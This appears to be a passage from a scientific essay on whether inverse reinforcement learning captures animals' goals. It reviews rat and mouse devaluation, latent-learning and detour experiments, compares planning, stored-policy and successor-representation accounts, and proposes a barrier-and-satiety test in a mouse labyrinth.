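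V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. Suppose a mouse usually walks from A to B and then to the water, where the run ends. With γ at 0.9, M(A,water) is 0.81, so if the water is worth 1, A is worth 0.81. If the water becomes worthless, the value of A falls to zero at once, without another visit.

A barrier between B and the water has no such immediate effect, because M still contains the old prediction and the mouse has to correct it through experience. If the mouse bumps into the barrier once and remains at B, then with a learning rate of 0.2, M(B,water) falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. The mouse therefore adapts much more slowly to a change in layout than to a change in reward.

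The three accounts predict the following for the first few runs after an animal has learned of a change.

| Change | Plans towards a goal | Stored policy | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food or drink loses its appeal | Stops seeking it at once | Carries on as before | Stops seeking it at once |
| Food appears in a maze the animal has explored | Takes a good route at once | Has to learn the turns | Heads towards it at once |
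| A barrier blocks the usual route | Takes the best detour at once | Returns to the blocked route | Favours the blocked route for a while |

### Devaluation and overtraining

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) ran the best-known devaluation experiment with a proper control. Rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever, while another kind arrived whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds. When the lever was returned and no food of either kind was given, rats put off the earned pellets pressed less than rats put off the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so general malaise or fear of the chamber cannot explain the difference.

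Like the devaluation result described earlier, this result counts against a pure stored policy. It is consistent with both planning and a successor representation, so it cannot distinguish between them.

If the inferred reward function is held fixed, IRL predicts no change in lever pressing after devaluation, because an illness that happens away from the lever alters neither the reward function nor the layout. To predict a change, the researcher has to specify in advance that the reward belongs to the pellet rather than the press, and how far the pellet's value has fallen. Devaluation therefore tests that assignment as well as the fitted values. The record of pressing cannot show whether the animal values the pellet or the press, just as its choices at the last junction could not show whether it valued water or turning left.

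In 1982, Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less after devaluation, whereas rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. A reward inferred from the long-trained rats' steady pressing before devaluation would have appeared to fit very well, but it would have failed to predict their behaviour once the food was devalued.

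The choice of data can make this problem worse, because IRL works best with many similar runs, and those are the most likely to be habitual. If any of the labyrinth mice's behaviour had become habitual, the way Ashwood and colleagues selected runs would have favoured it.

But overtraining does not always have this effect. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats with two levers, each for a different food, still pressed less for a devalued food after long training. The thirsty mice in the labyrinth had many paths to choose from but only one reward, water, so it is unclear which result applies to them. A researcher could find out by devaluing the water after a few visits in some mice and after hundreds in others.

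### Learning a maze without a reward

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the classic study of latent learning in 1930. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group found food at the end every day and soon made few errors. A second group never found food and improved only slightly. A third group first found food on day 11, and on day 12 it made about as few errors as the group that had always found food.

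The drop in errors is too fast for the simple direct learner described earlier, which turned correctly 51.2 per cent of the time after one success. With 14 choices, its expected errors would fall only from 7 to 6.8 after one rewarded run. Even with ten times the learning rate, they would fall only to 5.3. The rats must have learned something about the layout without being rewarded for it, and either a map used for planning or a successor representation could explain this.

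A reward function fitted to the first ten days would assign little reward to the end of the maze and, if left unchanged, would fail to predict the sudden improvement. If the researcher added a reward for food on day 11 and solved the model again, it would predict the improvement well. The assumption that the animal knows the maze carries over to the new condition, but the researcher has to supply the food reward separately from the fit.

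A mouse can plan a route to a new port only through corridors it remembers. Ke and colleagues suggest that the labyrinth mice did not know the whole maze. If so, this kind of transfer would be limited.

### Blocked routes and moved barriers

In another experiment from 1930, Tolman and Honzik gave rats three routes to food, one short, one medium and one long. The short and medium routes shared their last stretch. Rats preferred the short route and took the medium one if the short one was blocked near its start. When a barrier in the shared stretch blocked both routes, most rats that reached it by the short route went back and took the long one, although the medium route had been their usual second choice until then.

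A rat with only stored preferences would have tried the medium route next, and so would a rat that used a successor representation and had met the barrier only once. The result is therefore better evidence of planning than devaluation is. But *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) reviews later work and notes that rats often need several exposures to a set of paths before they shift to the best shortcut, and sometimes fail to choose it at all.

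Their own experiment is the most thorough recent version. Nine rats learned to find chocolate milk at a hidden spot in an open square of 100 removable floor sections. The researchers then removed sections to create gaps that the rats could not cross, and changed the layout 25 times. Each layout lasted for ten trials with different starting points, and each trial lasted up to 45 seconds. Eighteen people did the same task in virtual reality.

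De Cothi and colleagues compared the paths with those of three simulated learners. The model-free learner, which stored the values of actions, kept returning to the region of its old route and often failed. The model-based learner, which searched through possible routes, usually found good paths once it had explored the new layout. The learner with a successor representation at first made errors similar to those of the model-free learner, but began to avoid dead ends after a few trials.

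The successor representation explained the rats' moves best on 60 per cent of trials. Over all the rat data, its log-likelihood was 225 units better than the planner's and 842 better than the model-free learner's, and the ranking held across individual rats. But the rats took near-optimal paths on some first trials with a new layout, which the successor representation does not readily explain. They may mix methods or plan with a partly outdated map. The comparison included only these three learners, so another kind of planner might fit the rats' behaviour better.

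The rats performed worse than the planner, especially in the first five trials after each change. They clearly wanted the chocolate milk, and the researchers knew exactly where it was. Even with the correct reward, an IRL model that assumed full knowledge of the new layout would have overestimated how well the rats did.

*Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* describes 14 mice in a maze with dead ends, movable barriers and more than one correct route. All of them solved the detour problems, but different mice settled on different detours and kept to them. If two detours are about equally good, a soft-optimal mouse should alternate between them. The lasting differences between mice suggest that each mouse repeated what had worked for it, which is what we would expect from a stored policy or a habit of repetition.

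The same mice took between 3 and 18 days to learn the best route through the first maze, and those that explored more at the start needed fewer days. Early exploration in the detour task also predicted later performance. A mouse that adapts poorly to a barrier may therefore know less about the maze because it explored less.

### A decisive experiment in the labyrinth

The original labyrinth is unsuitable for a detour test because it is a full binary tree (*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, 2026). Its branches never rejoin, so a barrier on the way to the water would leave the mouse no other route. The experimenter would have to link two branches to create a second, longer route to the water port. The link should be open from the first night so that the mice can learn both routes.

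The experimenter would then record thirsty mice for several nights and fit a reward with separate terms for water, home and a few other features. The experimenter has to settle every part of the model before the conditions change, including the discount factor and any rules for switching between modes. Otherwise, if a prediction failed, the model could be adjusted afterwards to match the new behaviour.

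Predictions from the inferred reward should be compared with those of a policy copied from the same nights of behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines a baseline policy that uses the observed probability of each action in familiar states and chooses at random elsewhere. For mice, a fairer baseline would also use the last few nodes visited, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that these help to predict the next turn. The comparison should also include a successor representation.

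Suppose a mouse at a junction can reach water in two steps by turning left or six by turning right, and it turns left 90 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.9 and a reward for water alone, the fitted reward is 7.10. The experimenter then blocks the left path just before the water, so that a mouse that turns left has to walk back to the junction. Solving the soft Bellman equation again with the reward held at 7.10 predicts 41 per cent left turns, while the copied policy still predicts 90 per cent.

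Under the frozen reward, a soft-optimal mouse still enters the blocked arm fairly often, because a wasted trip delays it by only two steps in this model. A researcher who expected the mouse never to turn left would misjudge the result, so the prediction should come from the solved model rather than from intuition.

The scores separate the two models clearly, even over ten choices.

| Left turns out of ten, after the barrier | Frozen reward (bits per decision) | Copied policy (bits per decision) |
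|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.76 | −3.32 |
| 4 | −0.97 | −2.05 |
| 9 | −1.24 | −0.47 |

Four left turns would be evidence that the mouse is pursuing the inferred reward, and nine would be evidence that it is following a stored policy. If the mouse never turned left, the fitted reward, held fixed, would still predict its choices much better than the stored policy would, but the mouse would be more consistent than the fit implied. One mouse's choices are not independent of each other, so the experiment needs several mice, and the two predictions should be compared separately for each mouse.

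The timing of left turns matters as much as their total number. After enough failed runs, a mouse that learns a policy directly or uses a successor representation will also stop turning left, so the first few choices after the mouse finds the barrier are the most informative. A better test would let the mouse discover the barrier without turning left at the junction, for example by entering the blocked arm through a temporary opening elsewhere. The mouse would then have no failed left turn to learn from, and an immediate change at the junction would be hard to explain except by planning.

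Testing a change of need requires a second port with a different drink, such as water with another flavour. Before the test, the mouse drinks one of the two until it loses interest. The experimenter then measures how much of each drink it will take from bottles outside the maze, and lowers the frozen reward for the sated drink to match. Both ports stay dry during the test so that the mouse cannot learn from new outcomes. A shift towards the other port by about the predicted amount would be evidence that the mouse pursues the inferred reward, while an unchanged preference would be evidence that the inferred reward only copies the mouse's policy. The second drink helps distinguish a change in preference from sleepiness or lower activity, which would reduce visits to both ports.

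Testing both changes can identify the intermediate case. A mouse that changes its behaviour immediately after drinking but keeps entering the blocked arm for several runs behaves as a successor representation predicts. Its inferred reward would predict its behaviour after drinking but not after the arm was blocked.

### When failure reflects ignorance

In the dark, a mouse has to touch the barrier to discover it, so its choices before first contact should not count as evidence against the inferred reward. Even after contact, the mouse may expect the barrier to disappear. If it is used to the port going dry and then working again, it has some reason to check. It may also be curious about a new object.

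A mouse may also not know that a drink is worth less to it when it is sated. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained to press a lever while hungry pressed just as much when they were no longer hungry, unless they had previously eaten that food while sated. They had to learn that the food was worth less to them when they were full. A sated mouse that heads for its usual port might be following a stored policy, or it might not have learned this about the drink. Letting every mouse taste both drinks while sated, days before the test, would remove this ambiguity.

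The experimenter can also test separately whether the mouse knows about the barrier. A mouse that slows down or turns round before its whiskers reach the barrier evidently remembers it. If such a mouse still drinks eagerly when offered water and still turns left nine times out of ten, the stored policy explains its behaviour better than ignorance of the barrier does.

Researchers can also model the mouse's beliefs, as inverse rational control does. But if they can choose those beliefs after seeing the mouse's choices, they can blame almost any failed prediction on the mouse having a mistaken map. They should therefore estimate the rule for how mice learn about barriers from other mice or earlier barriers, and keep both that rule and the reward fixed.
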